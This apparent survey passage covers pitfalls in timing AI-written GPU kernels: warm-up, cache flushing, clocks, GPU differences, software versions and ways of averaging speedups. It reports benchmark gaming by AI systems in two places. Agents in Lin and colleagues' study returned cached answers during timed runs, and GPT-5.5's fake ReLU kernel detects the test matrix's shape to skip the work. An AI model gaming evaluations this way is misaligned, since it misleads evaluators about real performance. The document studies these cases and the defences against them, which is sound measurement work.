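### How much warm-up is enough

Ten warm-up runs can be enough for the CPU's cache but too few for the GPU. MLC's *Measuring and Analyzing GPU Kernel Performance*, a chapter in an online book on kernel programming, reports stability tests on a B200 with a 2048×2048 matrix multiplication. The measured times were still falling after 50 warm-up runs and had settled by 500. Sul and Ré also use 500 warm-up runs in *ThunderKittens 2.0*, the release notes for a Stanford library for writing kernels. They do this so that the GPU's power draw, which affects its clock speed, can reach a steady level.

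The number of runs is a poor measure of warm-up because it ignores how long each run takes. Three runs of the original KernelBench ReLU task last about 0.04 milliseconds, while three runs of a 15-millisecond task last 45 milliseconds. *KernelFoundry* (2026), a system that improves kernels by evolutionary search, first runs the kernel a few times to estimate its speed, then warms up for at least one second and at least ten runs.

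The order of the measurements also matters, because if a harness times all the baseline's runs first, the GPU may still be settling during those runs and have settled by the time the new kernel runs. *What Irregularity Costs* (2026), which compares three programming languages on one GPU workload, avoids this by running the programs in turn within each repetition and changing which one goes first. It also compares the first and second halves of each program's timings to check that the alternation worked. MLC also recommends alternating the order.

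### Warm and cold caches

The L2 cache is warm if it still holds a kernel's data from an earlier run, and cold if it doesn't. Mao (2025), in *CUDA Performance Hot VS Cold Measurement*, measured the difference in run time with a kernel that copies an array on an NVIDIA RTX 3090. The input and output together took up 6 MB, the size of the GPU's L2 cache. Over 10,000 runs, a copy took an average of 0.0095 milliseconds with a warm cache and 0.0141 milliseconds, or 48% longer, when the program flushed the cache before each run.

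The effect on the copying itself is probably larger than 48%, because both times likely include the same small launch delay. In both conditions, the program waits for the GPU to finish each run before starting the next.

Mao notes that the difference may be negligible if memory traffic doesn't limit the kernel, or if the cache is too small to help. Whether the cache is too small depends on the GPU. The three BF16 matrices in a 4096×4096 multiplication take up about 101 MB, which fits in the B200's 128 MB L2 cache but not in the A100's 40 MB. Without a cache flush, a test of this multiplication can therefore be warm on the B200 and largely cold on the A100.

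The speedup changes whenever the cache helps one program more than the other. Suppose a baseline performs two steps, each taking the times measured in Mao's copy test, and a fused kernel does both in the time of one. All times are in microseconds.

| Cache before each run | Baseline | Fused kernel | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warm | 9.5 + 9.5 | 9.5 | 2.00× |
| Cold | 14.1 + 9.5 | 14.1 | 1.67× |

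After a cache flush, the baseline's first step has to read from global memory, but its second step reads the first step's result from the cache. The flush therefore slows only one of the baseline's two steps but the whole fused kernel, so fusion looks less useful.

In *CUDA-L2*'s measurements, by contrast, the speedup was larger when kernels ran at random intervals than when they ran back to back. Its kernels' average speedup over PyTorch's matrix multiplication was 1.29× at random intervals and 1.22× back to back. Over the best-tuned version of NVIDIA's library, it was 1.16× and 1.11×. The pauses can change the GPU's clock speed as well as the state of its cache, so this test doesn't separate the two causes.

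#### Which condition is realistic

Menlo argues for timing kernels with a cold cache, because a large model runs many other kernels between two uses of the same one, and their data replaces what the first run left in the cache.

The argument for a warm cache is that a kernel often reads the output of the kernel just before it, and part of that output may still be in L2. Nsight Compute, NVIDIA's tool for profiling individual kernels, flushes all the GPU's caches by default. Mao says this makes the results more repeatable but may be the wrong choice for studying a kernel inside a larger application.

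Both arguments can apply to the same kernel. In a linear layer of a deployed model, the previous kernel has just written the input, but the GPU may not have read the weights since the last pass through the model. A realistic test would therefore use a warm input and cold weights. Flushing the cache makes both cold, while repeating the kernel without flushing makes both warm if they fit in the cache. Atkins and MacLeod warn that supplying a new input for each run may leave the weights in the cache, which is the reverse of the realistic case. When a model generates text for one user, the weights are far larger than the input, so a fully cold cache is the better approximation.

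#### Ways to clear the cache

Sul and Ré found that flushing the cache noticeably slows the kernel that follows, even if the timer starts after the flush. A likely reason is that the data written to clear the cache is still in L2, and the GPU has to move it to global memory while the kernel is loading its own data.

When the inputs are smaller than three times the L2 cache, they instead rotate through several copies of the inputs, so that each run's data pushes earlier runs' data out of the cache. This works well for a bare matrix multiplication. But KernelBench programs keep their weights inside the model, so a harness would have to rotate copies of the whole model, and flushing the cache is simpler.

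Developers can also clear the wrong cache by mistake. As MLC points out, PyTorch's `torch.cuda.empty_cache()` releases unused memory that PyTorch has reserved, but doesn't clear the L2 cache.

An implausibly fast result can reveal a missing cache flush. Menlo's engineers measured one of their kernels at more than 100% of the highest speed they had observed on their GPU. After they added a flush, every result was below 100%.

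Reusing the same inputs also makes cheating easier. Lin and colleagues found that AI agents wrote programs that computed an answer once, during the correctness check, and returned the stored copy in the timed runs. Flushing L2 doesn't prevent this, because the stored answer can be in global memory. Their harness therefore copies the inputs before every run and shifts their addresses by 256 bytes, so that programs can't recognise an input by its address.

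#### Cache effects in KernelBench-Verified

Zhang and colleagues say they use three warm-up runs to populate the caches, and they mention no cache flush before the timed runs. On small inputs, their comparison of GPT-5.5 with PyTorch would therefore use warm caches.

But at least some of their inputs were too large for this to matter. GPT-5.5's fake ReLU kernel, which returned its input unchanged, scored a 374× speedup. The original ReLU task took 13 µs on an H100, so the same speedup there would mean a running time of about 0.03 µs, which is too short for any kernel launched from Python. They must therefore have used the enlarged version, which takes about 7 milliseconds. The enlarged softmax task has a matrix of 4,096 by 393,216 numbers, which takes up 6.4 GB in 32-bit form, so a 128 MB L2 cache could hold only 2% of it.

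### What each clock counts

A harness can time a program with the CPU's clock, CUDA events or a profiler. MLC distinguishes these methods by the work each one includes in its measurement.

| Clock | CPU work for the call | Idle time on the GPU | Kernel execution |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPU clock, waiting for the GPU to finish | included | included | included |
| CUDA events | included only if the GPU has to wait for it | included | included |
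| Profiler's time for each kernel | excluded | excluded | included |

MLC timed a 4096×4096 BF16 multiplication followed by ReLU on a B200. CUDA events around the whole operation gave a median of 105.2 µs, 6.5% longer than the 98.7 µs total from Proton, Triton's profiler, which averaged 87.0 µs for the multiplication and 11.7 µs for ReLU. Idle time before and between the kernels would produce such a gap, but some of it could be ordinary variation because the two figures come from separate runs.

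A profiler's total can also be longer than the operation actually took. Some programs start one kernel before the previous one has finished, so adding their separate times counts the overlap twice.

#### Events on very short kernels

The gap between event times and profiler times can be much wider. For one small matrix multiplication, Menlo's engineers measured 103.9 µs with events and 71.4 µs with Nsight Compute. The kernel finished before the CPU, which was running Python, issued the end event, so the event-based time included the GPU's wait.

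This can hide a speedup because it adds a different delay to each program. If the CPU needs 104 µs to issue the end event, a kernel that takes 71 µs and one that takes 35 µs are both measured at 104 µs, so a real 2× speedup appears as 1×. Menlo's engineers fixed the problem by queueing a large untimed multiplication first, to give the CPU a head start. Atkins and MacLeod consider it cleaner to queue a command that makes the GPU wait for a fixed number of clock cycles.

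A profiler's time may not be correct either. Nsight Compute locks the GPU to a lower clock speed by default. On a larger multiplication, Menlo measured 677 µs with Nsight Compute and 535 µs with an event timer. With the lock off, the profiler time fell to 575 µs. *Instruction-Aware Transfer of GPU Implementation Crossovers* (2026) found that the lock made the kernels it tested 1.82 to 1.84 times slower.

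#### CPU overhead in a 24-microsecond kernel

*Four Counter-Intuitive Lessons from Deep-Diving GPU Kernel Dispatch Overhead* (2026) concerns a sparse attention kernel that runs for about 24 µs on a B200. The developers divided one timed call into its parts:

| Step | Time (µs) |
|---|---|
| Python chooses the kernel and checks the input's shape | 0.3 |
| Python reads seven memory addresses | 0.6 |
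| A small C program updates and launches a CUDA graph | 3.9 |
| The GPU runs the kernel | 24.4 |
| Total | 29.2 |

The CPU's reported share is 22%, but the first three steps add up to 4.8 µs, or 16% of the 29.2 µs total. With these timings, doubling the kernel's speed would make the whole call only 1.72× faster, reducing it from 29.2 to 17.0 µs.

They also launched the kernel in different ways. It took 38.4 µs through the ordinary Triton route, 25.0 µs with a direct call to NVIDIA's driver and 21.4 µs as a ready-made CUDA graph. Timing a baseline through the ordinary Triton route and a new program as a CUDA graph would show a speedup of 1.79× even if both ran the same kernel.

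Installing a profiling library made every CUDA call 8% to 15% slower, even when nobody was profiling. Because the baseline made many more calls than the optimised program, the library slowed the baseline more and inflated the measured speedup. The speedup fell when the developers disabled the library.

#### CPU clocks and waiting

Times measured with a CPU clock can include delays unrelated to the programs being compared. At first, *What Irregularity Costs* timed one launch at a time. While the CPU waits for a result, the operating system may put the program to sleep, and waking it takes about 130 µs. This delay affected the programs unevenly, and one appeared to have occasional runs four times as long as normal. A separate check showed that its kernel took the same time throughout.

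The solution was to launch the kernel several times before waiting for it to finish, then divide the total time by the number of launches. *KernelFoundry* does the same because waiting after every run added significant overhead to very fast kernels. It also found a related problem in the benchmark by Lange and colleagues, where timings of backward operations, which compute gradients for training, also include the overhead of PyTorch's automatic differentiation.

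The right clock depends on whether the claim is about the GPU's own work, as it was for Hari and colleagues, or about the time a user waits. A speedup ratio is valid only if both times come from the same clock.

AMD's *Performance measurement methodology in AgentKernelArena* (2026) shows how a baseline and a new kernel can accidentally be timed by different methods. For Triton kernels, AMD's benchmark normally times a CUDA graph that replays the kernel many times, which removes most of the launch overhead. If it can't record a graph for one of the two kernels, it times ordinary launches of that kernel with events instead. The benchmark logs both methods and whether they match, and AMD advises treating any mismatched result as suspect.

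### Published timing protocols

Research groups use very different timing protocols. *The FM Agent* (Li, Wu and colleagues at Baidu, 2025) increased the warm-up for its KernelBench tests from 1 run to 32 and the timed runs from 10 to 128. It also tightened the correctness tolerance, but it doesn't report how each change affected the scores. The table lists this protocol and seven others in order of increasing warm-up.

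| Source | Warm-up | Timed runs | L2 cache | Summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 3 runs | 10 | filled by the warm-up | mean |
| *How Much of a Real Workload Can LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Actually Reach?* | 5 runs | 100, first discarded | cold | not specified |
| AMD | 10 runs | 100 | not specified | mean |
| Lin and colleagues | 10 runs | 3 × 50 | 256 MB written before each run | mean |
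| Menlo | 10 runs | 20 | flushed before each run | median |
| Li, Wu and colleagues | 32 runs | 128 | not specified | not specified |
| Sul and Ré | 500 runs | 100 | rotated inputs | mean |
| *KernelFoundry* | at least 1 second and 10 runs | at least 1 second and 10 runs | not specified | not specified |

Sul and Ré estimate that timing choices can change a result by up to 10%. These choices include whether to record events around every run or only around the whole batch, how to clear the cache, and whether to use C++ or PyTorch for the harness. If two groups with different protocols report speedups of 1.20× and 1.25×, the difference could come entirely from the timing. A 10% error can't account for a speedup of 2.08×, the smallest that Li, Wu and colleagues report over torch.compile.

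The choice between mean and median matters more when there are few runs. In MLC's 20 event measurements of the multiplication with ReLU, the median was 105.2 µs, but the slowest run took 131.2 µs. If the other runs were typical, one run that slow would raise the mean of 10 runs by 2.5% and the mean of 100 runs by 0.25%, but would hardly change the median. Sul and Ré time all 100 runs together with a single pair of events, so they can calculate only a mean and can't tell whether any individual run was slow.

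Every protocol also requires that no other program use the GPU during the timed runs. *KREX* notes that other programs sharing the GPU change the score if they run during timing, but don't affect the result of the correctness check. The harness in *What Irregularity Costs* does not start if another process is using much of the GPU's memory.

*How Much of a Real Workload Can LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Actually Reach?* re-timed every kernel that had appeared faster than its baseline, and three of them no longer did. The researchers conclude that a harness's first timings tend to overstate the speedup. The three cases don't establish that, because random variation would produce the same pattern. It makes some kernels with speedups near 1× look faster than the baseline and others look slower, but only those that looked faster were timed again. Re-timing the kernels just below 1× as well would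 show whether the harness is biased towards the new kernels or only noisy.

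## The same kernel on different GPUs, clock speeds and software versions

A careful harness can measure a speedup to within a few percent on one machine, but on another GPU the same kernel may have half the speedup or be slower than the baseline. The GPU's clock speed, the input values and the software version can also change the speedup.

### One set of kernels on six GPUs

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *KernelBenchX*, measured how well speedups carry over between GPUs. Their benchmark has 176 tasks in 15 categories, including activation functions, losses, matrix multiplication and fused chains of operations. They tested five ways of writing Triton kernels. Claude, a second general-purpose model and AutoTriton, a model trained for Triton, each had one attempt per task. The other two, GEAK and KernelAgent, are agent systems in which DeepSeek-V3.2 revises its kernels over several rounds.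 (The paper's text and its results table give different names for the second general-purpose model, but it produced no correct kernels, so the speedups don't depend on which name is right.)

Wang and colleagues timed the correct kernels (143, judging by the success rates) on two consumer cards, the RTX 4090 and RTX 5090, and four data-centre GPUs, the A100, H800, H20 and L20. They used the same versions of PyTorch and Triton on every machine and timed the eager baseline again on each one.

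The median kernel's highest speedup on any machine was 2.15 times its lowest. The mean ratio was 2.73× and the maximum was 21.4×. A kernel with the median ratio might have a speedup of 1.4× on its best GPU and 0.65× on its worst.

The share of correct kernels that were slower than PyTorch ranged from 18% on the A100 to 76% on the L20, or about 26 and 109 kernels if all 143 ran on both. A lab with only A100s would conclude that most of these kernels beat PyTorch, even though most were slower on the L20. Pooling the results hides this difference, giving a median speedup of 1.0008× with 46.6% of kernels slower than PyTorch.

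The best and worst of six measurements differ more than two typical ones do. If a kernel's speedups follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, a 2.15× ratio between the highest and lowest speedups on six GPUs corresponds to about 1.4× between two GPUs picked at random. Timing noise also widens the range. The machines may also have had different CPUs, which would change the launch overhead of short kernels.

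### Why both times change with the chip

A speedup stays the same on a new GPU if the baseline and the new kernel both get faster by the same factor. Two kernels limited entirely by memory bandwidth should behave this way, because extra bandwidth helps both equally. The speedup changes when arithmetic limits one kernel and memory limits the other, since GPUs differ in their ratio of arithmetic throughput to memory bandwidth.

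Suppose an eager program multiplies matrices at the GPU's peak rate, then runs several smaller steps that only move data. A new kernel fuses everything and avoids that extra traffic, but multiplies at half the peak rate. If the multiplication has 250 operations for every byte of traffic saved, then

speedup = (1 + R/250) / 2

where R is the number of operations the GPU can do in the time it takes to move one byte. The table applies this to the six GPU types in the original KernelBench study, using the specifications that Ouyang and colleagues list. It ignores launch overhead and caches.

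| GPU | Peak FP16 rate (trillion operations/s) | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | R | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L40S | 362 | 864 | 419 | 1.34× |
| L4 | 121 | 300 | 403 | 1.31× |
| H100 | 990 | 3,350 | 295 | 1.09× |
| T4 | 65 | 300 | 217 | 0.93× |
| A10G | 125 | 600 | 208 | 0.92× |
| A100 | 312 | 1,935 | 161 | 0.82× |

The same code is faster than the baseline on three GPUs and slower on the other three. The kernel's speedup is larger on the L4 than on the H100, by far the fastest chip in the table, because the L4's memory is slow relative to its arithmetic and reducing memory traffic therefore helps more.

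Cache size also affects how much time fusion saves. HackerNoon lists an L2 cache of 50 MB for the H100 and 40 MB for the A100. If an eager program writes a 45 MB intermediate result and reads it back, most of it may still be in L2 on the H100, while the A100 has to fetch more of it from global memory. A fused kernel avoids that round trip on both GPUs but saves more time on the A100.

The baseline also depends on how well the chip maker has tuned its library for the GPU being tested. According to the blog post *Why are CUDA kernels hard to optimize?*, library developers have to optimise their kernels again for every new GPU family, and rarely used operations get less attention. A new kernel may therefore beat PyTorch on a recent GPU partly because the library is still poorly tuned for that GPU.

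AI-written kernels also need tuning for each chip. Wang and colleagues note that none of their five methods was designed to accept information about the target GPU. They suggest starting from a correct kernel and searching for the best block sizes and similar settings on each chip. They don't explain why the L20 had so many slow kernels.

### Earlier results from KernelBench

Ouyang and colleagues did a similar test with their early-2025 kernels, timing eager PyTorch separately on each GPU. These are the fast_1 scores for DeepSeek R1:

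| Level | L40S | H100 | A100 | L4 | T4 | A10G |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12% | 16% | 16% | 15% | 22% | 12% |
| 2 | 36% | 42% | 38% | 36% | 46% | 47% |

Of the 62 correct kernels R1 wrote at Level 2, 26 failed to beat PyTorch on the L40S and 15 failed to on the A10G. This difference is much smaller than the one between the A100 and L20 in *KernelBenchX*. R1's Level 1 score may be high on the T4 because this older GPU has no TF32 mode, so PyTorch's 32-bit convolutions can't use tensor cores. That can't explain the Level 2 result on the A10G, which does have TF32.

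The choice of GPU changed the models' scores more than it changed their ranking. At Levels 1 and 2, R1 beat DeepSeek V3, and V3 beat Llama 3.1 70B, on all six GPUs. At Level 3, V3 beat R1 on all six.

When the prompt included the GPU's specifications, R1's Level 2 scores fell to 33% on the L40S, 35% on the H100 and 31% on the A100. R1 started using tensor-core instructions in some kernels, but Ouyang and colleagues observed that such ambitious optimisations tended to come with more errors.

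*KernelGenBench* (2026) compares whole kernel-writing systems on 110 PyTorch operations and six hardware platforms, including non-NVIDIA ones. Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, running Opus 4.6, wrote correct kernels for 83% to 96% of the operations, depending on the platform. But the speedup of its kernels was 0.86× on NVIDIA hardware and only 0.18× on one of the other platforms. The systems also ranked differently on chips from the Chinese company Iluvatar CoreX. The systems apparently wrote new kernels for each platform, so these results also depend on the model's knowledge of each platform and the quality of that platform's compiler.

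### How a GPU changes its clock speed

A GPU constantly adjusts the clock speed of its arithmetic units. It lowers the clock to save power when it has little work, and raises it under load if it is cool enough and below its power limit. When it gets too hot or reaches the power limit, it lowers the clock again, which is called throttling.

A GPU's clock speed during a test can differ from its advertised boost clock, which is a guaranteed minimum. *Energy efficiency of a GPU-based computing system for High Energy Physics experiments* (2026) measured several NVIDIA GPUs under steady load, and most ran 5% to 16% above that minimum. Their memory clocks have no such boost and stayed close to specification.

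A demanding workload can push a GPU's clock well below its maximum. In Chips and Cheese's *nvidias h100 funny l2 and tons of bandwidth*, an H100 with a 350-watt power limit sometimes dropped to 1,395 MHz, just under 80% of its maximum, while an A100 with a 400-watt limit held a steady 1,410 MHz.

*The Illusion of Power Capping in LLM Decode* (2026) gives the rule of thumb that a kernel limited by arithmetic speeds up and slows down with the clock, while one limited by memory doesn't. Suppose a baseline limited by arithmetic takes 1 ms and a new kernel limited by memory takes 0.8 ms, a speedup of 1.25×. If the clock drops to 80% of its original speed, the baseline takes 1.25 ms and the new kernel still takes 0.8 ms, so the speedup rises to 1.56×.

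If arithmetic speed limits both programs, a lower clock doesn't change the speedup as long as both are measured at the same clock. According to *Hardware-Attributed Operator Profiling for PyTorch* (2026), the clock typically varies by 5% to 15% between measurements taken minutes or hours apart. A 15% difference could make an unchanged program appear 1.15 times as fast in one measurement as in another.

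The error isn't always random. As the same paper points out, an optimised program may draw less power than its baseline, which lets the GPU run it at a higher clock and increases the measured speedup. Overheating during a long baseline run has the same effect. (The paper describes throttling as reducing the baseline's measured time, but a slower clock makes it longer.)

Users can get part of that extra speed in practice if the new kernel makes up most of a GPU's workload, because the GPU then runs at the higher clock for them too. In a large model, other kernels largely determine the power draw and temperature, so much of the benefit may disappear.

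Cloud machines that are supposed to be identical can also run at different speeds, and *whats actually inside your gpu kernel benchmark number* (2026) found differences of about 25%. A new compiler setting seemed to make a program 14% faster, but the provider had assigned the second run to a faster machine. Running both versions one after the other on the same machine revealed the mistake.

The CPU's clock speed also varies, which matters for short kernels. In NVIDIA's 2019 talk *Best Practices When Benchmarking CUDA Applications*, launching an empty kernel took 2.7 µs on average, with a standard deviation of 16%.

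### Faster multiplication on predictable numbers

A GPU can multiply matrices of the same size at different speeds depending on the values in them. In 2024, the PyTorch developer Horace He described a comparison between two NVIDIA libraries. CUTLASS, which supplies building blocks for matrix multiplication kernels, reached 288 trillion operations per second, while cuBLAS reached 258 trillion. CUTLASS appeared about 12% faster because its own profiler had used more predictable input values.

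Power use explains this, because a transistor uses energy when it switches between 0 and 1. If the numbers in a matrix are all alike, or have many zeros in their binary form, fewer transistors switch. The GPU then draws less power and can keep a higher clock speed without reaching its power limit.

Horace He's test code for *Strangely, Matrix Multiplications Run Faster When Given "Predictable" Data!*, posted as Chillee, multiplies 8192×8192 BF16 matrices filled in different ways, such as with random numbers, zeros or twos. It goes through the input types ten times in random order and takes the median, so a gradual change in temperature shouldn't favor one type.

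A second program tests the explanation on an H100 by changing the power limit between 150 and 500 watts. At each limit, it lowers the maximum clock in steps of 100 MHz until the multiplication loses 10% of its speed. If power is the constraint, the first steps should barely slow the multiplication, because the GPU was already running below the maximum clock.

Sul and Ré had the same problem on B200s in 2026. CUTLASS kernels consistently seemed 100 to 150 trillion operations per second faster than their own when they used the CUTLASS profiler, and they half suspected NVIDIA of reserving secret compiler optimisations for its own code. The kernels seemed faster because the profiler rounds its inputs to whole numbers by default. Sul and Ré now give every kernel bit-for-bit identical random inputs.

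Identical inputs make the comparison fair, but the choice of inputs can still affect the speedup. Suppose a new kernel runs at 230 trillion operations per second and draws too little power to reach the power limit. Its speedup is 0.89× over a library that runs at 258 trillion on random numbers. Predictable numbers could raise the library to 288 trillion without making the new kernel faster, which would lower the speedup to 0.80×.

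Input values mainly affect the clock speed in large matrix multiplications and other work that brings the GPU to its power limit. They should make little difference for a small kernel that never gets near the limit.

### Fixed or varying clocks

A varying clock can also hide a real speedup. This happened with the custom timing loop described earlier, because its pauses let the GPU slow down. The researchers who wrote that loop now advise against custom timing loops and re-time kernels with KernelBench's timing function.

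This was one of ten measurement errors that *How Much of a Real Workload Can LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Actually Reach?* reports across 19 experiments. Two of the ten hid real results. The researchers caught four of the errors by running a hand-written kernel they knew to be good through the whole pipeline. Other benchmark developers could easily do the same, which would help catch errors that make good kernels look bad.

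A pause can be harmless if a warm-up follows it before timing starts. Sul and Ré leave the GPU idle for half a second between two kernels so that it can cool down. They then warm it up to a steady power draw and run the timed series without pauses.

Locking the clock with NVIDIA's command-line tool removes most of this variation. The locked speed has to be one that the GPU can maintain, or the GPU will still throttle. *Hardware-Attributed Operator Profiling for PyTorch* therefore measures the clock speed that the GPU sustains under load and locks it there instead of at the peak.

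Locking a GPU's clock speed too low gives repeatable but misleading results. By default, NVIDIA's Nsight Compute profiler holds a GB200 at 1.094 GHz, 53% of its usual 2.062 GHz, and an A100 at about 77% of its usual speed, according to *Instruction-Aware Transfer of GPU Implementation Crossovers*. If arithmetic limits a kernel, comparing the two GPUs under these locks understates the GB200's advantage by a factor of about 1.45.

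The low clock also slows arithmetic relative to memory, which keeps its normal speed. At 53% of its normal clock, the H100 in the earlier example would have an R of 157 instead of 295. The fused kernel's speedup would fall from 1.09× to 0.81×, so the test would show a slowdown for a kernel that is faster than the baseline in normal use.

Measurements on real kernels show a similar shift. *Instruction-Aware Transfer of GPU Implementation Crossovers* compared 35 kernel and input combinations with the hardware limit for each. All 35 were further from their limits with the clock unlocked, by 0.1% to 47.1%. Because the change varied so much, no simple correction can convert results from the locked clock to the normal one.

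Some operators may have good reason to limit a GPU's clock speed, although the usual argument for leaving it free is that GPUs run that way in practice. In *PACER* (2026), setting a maximum frequency improved the performance of AI workloads by 3% to 7% over the GPU's own power management, because the GPU throttled less. It also made kernel times more stable.

*The Illusion of Power Capping in LLM Decode* notes that NERSC, a US supercomputing centre, lets users set a GPU power cap but not the clock speed. A power cap is a poor substitute for locking the clock because it has no effect while the GPU draws less power than the cap.

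Locking the clock at a sustainable speed is better for testing whether a code change helped. To estimate the time users will save, an evaluator should use the deployed system's clock settings and alternate between the two programs on one GPU. Recording the clock speed during both timings would let readers check that neither program ran at a faster clock speed.

### Software versions

Updating PyTorch, CUDA or the GPU driver can change the baseline even when its source code stays the same. A newer library may choose a different matrix multiplication kernel, and a newer compiler may fuse more operations. The blog post *The Million Dollar Matrix Multiply* lists library versions among the causes of slow matrix multiplication, along with power throttling and the alignment of data in memory.

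Studies of kernel speedups use many different versions of PyTorch. Ouyang and colleagues used 2.5.0, Pramodith B used 2.9.1, Wang and colleagues used 2.10.0, and *How Much of a Real Workload Can LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Actually Reach?* used 2.14.0. None of them reports timing the same kernels under two versions, so we can't tell from their results how much the version affects the measured speedups.

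Even a list of software versions can be ambiguous. Wang and colleagues report CUDA 11.8 and a PyTorch build for CUDA 12.8. PyTorch's packages normally include their own CUDA libraries, so the baseline kernels probably came from version 12.8.

Ma, Hanindhito and colleagues, in *GEMM the new Gem*, provide a much-quoted figure for how much software can matter. At the University of Texas, they timed matrix multiplication with a simple CUDA kernel, PyTorch, cuBLAS and CUTLASS, and found up to 84.39-fold variation on an H200. This is not a comparison of software versions, and most of such a range comes from numerical precision and the use of tensor cores. Their times for two 4096×4096 matrices on an A100 make this clear:

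| Change | Before (ms) | After (ms) | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple FP32 kernel to cuBLAS in FP32 | 25.73 | 7.22 | 3.6× |
| cuBLAS in FP32 to TF32 on tensor cores | 7.22 | 0.81 | 8.9× |
| cuBLAS in TF32 to FP16 on tensor cores | 0.81 | 0.49 | 1.7× |
| All three | 25.73 | 0.49 | 52.5× |

The 84-fold variation is also the largest of five results on the H200. It comes from 16384×16384 matrices, while the variation for one long, thin shape was sevenfold.

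With the same precision and type of core, the choice of library mattered much less. On the A100, PyTorch, cuBLAS and CUTLASS took between 7.22 and 7.83 ms in FP32, a difference of 8%. At the same size in FP16 on tensor cores, the difference was 22%, but on the largest matrices CUTLASS took 1.9 times as long as cuBLAS. On one long, thin shape, PyTorch was about twice as fast as a direct cuBLAS call. PyTorch normally calls cuBLAS, so the two programs probably ran different kernels from that library.

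Benchmark designers have known about this sensitivity for decades. Ma and colleagues recount that the SPEC suite of 1989, a standard test of computer speed, included a program that multiplied 300×300 matrices. SPEC dropped it within two or three years because its score depended so heavily on the compiler. Ma and colleagues argue that matrix multiplication is now too central to AI for benchmarks to leave out, so evaluators should test it with several libraries, sizes and number formats.

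The PyTorch update that turned TF32 off by default for matrix multiplication certainly had a large effect. Based on the A100 times above, upgrading would have made a large 32-bit multiplication almost nine times slower, with no change to the program. The measured speedup over PyTorch of any AI-written kernel that did its own arithmetic would have risen by the same factor.

### Baseline times from an earlier run

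To save GPU time, an evaluator can time the baseline once, store the result and compare later kernels with it. If the software, GPU or clock has changed since then, the result is

reported speedup = current speedup × (stored baseline time / current baseline time)

Suppose an update makes the reference program 5% faster, but speedups are still calculated from a time stored before the update. A kernel with a current speedup of 0.97× would then have a reported speedup of 1.02× and count as a win under fast_1. If the stored time came from a cloud machine that was 25% slower, an exact copy of the reference program would appear 1.25 times as fast as the original.

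A change in precision can produce far larger errors. If the evaluator stored the 7.22 ms time for an FP32 multiplication and later switched to an NVIDIA container that enables TF32, a program that only called the same multiplication would take 0.81 ms and have a reported speedup of 8.9×.

Reusing a kernel's stored time while updating only the baseline causes the same kind of mismatch. This may have happened when Zhang and colleagues re-scored kernels against a TF32 baseline. A Triton kernel's own speed can also change when a new compiler version translates it differently.

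*How Much of a Real Workload Can LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Actually Reach?* compares each kernel with the fastest baseline, whether its time is stored or newly measured. This makes outdated stored times safer to use. If a stored time is too slow, a faster new measurement replaces it, so the stored time can't create a false speedup. If it is too fast, the kernel's speedup looks smaller than it is and may be missed entirely.

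## How averaging across tasks changes the ranking of models

Even with accurate timings for every kernel, an evaluator has to combine dozens or hundreds of speedups into one score. The choice of average can change which model ranks first, and so can the rules for failed tasks, slow kernels and repeated attempts.

### Four ways to combine speedups

For speedups s₁ to sₙ on n tasks, the two common means are

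arithmetic mean = (s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ) / n

geometric mean = (s₁ × s₂ × … × sₙ)^(1/n)

The median is the middle value when the speedups are sorted, and fast_p is the share of tasks with a correct kernel more than p times as fast as the baseline.

A few huge speedups can give a model a high arithmetic mean. The geometric mean depends on proportional gains, so going from 1× to 2× raises it as much as going from 10× to 20×, and a 0.5× cancels a 2×. A high median requires good speedups on at least half the tasks, regardless of the results on the rest. fast_1 measures how often a model beats the baseline, even if only slightly.

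Suppose model A scores 374× on one task and 0.9× on four others, while model B scores 1.5× on all five.

| Metric | A, five tasks | B, five tasks | A, without the first task | B, without the first task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 75.5× | 1.5× | 0.9× | 1.5× |
| Geometric mean | 3.0× | 1.5× | 0.9× | 1.5× |
| Median | 0.9× | 1.5× | 0.9× | 1.5× |
| fast_1 | 20% | 100% | 0% | 100% |

Model A wins on both means and loses on the other two metrics. Without its one large speedup, it loses on all four.

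Zhang and colleagues measured a 374× speedup for GPT-5.5's fake ReLU kernel, which returns the positive test values unchanged. The kernel takes this shortcut only if the input has 4,096 rows and 393,216 columns, as the test matrix does. For any other size, it runs a proper ReLU.

A single outlier matters less in a larger benchmark, but it still raises the arithmetic mean far more than the geometric mean. If one task has a 374× speedup and 99 others are at 0.9×, the arithmetic mean is 4.6× and the geometric mean is 0.96×. GPT-5.5's geometric mean on Level 1 was 1.37× under the original tests and 1.17× under the stricter ones. Replacing the 374× result with 1× would lower the original mean to about 1.29×, which is more than a third of that drop.

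*AKG kernel Agent* (2025), which describes a system that writes kernels for several kinds of chip, gives two reasons for using the geometric mean: outliers inflate arithmetic means, and the choice of baseline doesn't affect geometric ones. The second reason is true only of the ratio between the geometric means of two models that solved the same tasks. A faster baseline lowers the means themselves, as the switch to TF32 did.

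Unlike the geometric mean, the arithmetic mean of speedups can rank two programs differently depending on which one is the baseline. Suppose program P takes 1 ms on one task and 2 ms on another, and program Q takes 2 ms and 1 ms. P's speedups over Q are 2× and 0.5×, with an arithmetic mean of 1.25×. Q's speedups over P are 0.5× and 2×, which also average 1.25×, so each program appears to be 25% faster than the other. The geometric mean is 1× in both cases.

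None of these metrics measures the total time saved, because they give a task that takes a microsecond the same weight as one that takes a second. *How Much of a Real Workload Can LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Actually Reach?* profiled seven real workloads and found that the kernels a model might replace took up between 8.9% and 58.2% of the running time. In language models and other transformers, matrix multiplication and attention kernels from existing libraries took up 80% to 86%. The researchers estimated that the whole program would realistically gain about 1%.

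### A ranking that changes with the metric

In Zhang and colleagues' overall results, which use the TF32 baseline and the stricter tests, the same seven models rank differently by geometric mean than by fast_1.

| Model | Geometric mean | Rank | fast_1 | Rank | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.88× | 1 | 53.0% | 1 | 98.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.80× | 2 | 51.4% | 2 | 90.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.61× | 3 | 39.7% | 7 | 89.9% |
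| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.60× | 4 | 42.1% | 4 | 87.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.57× | 5 | 40.5% | 6 | 94.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.48× | 6 | 42.9% | 3 | 96.8% |
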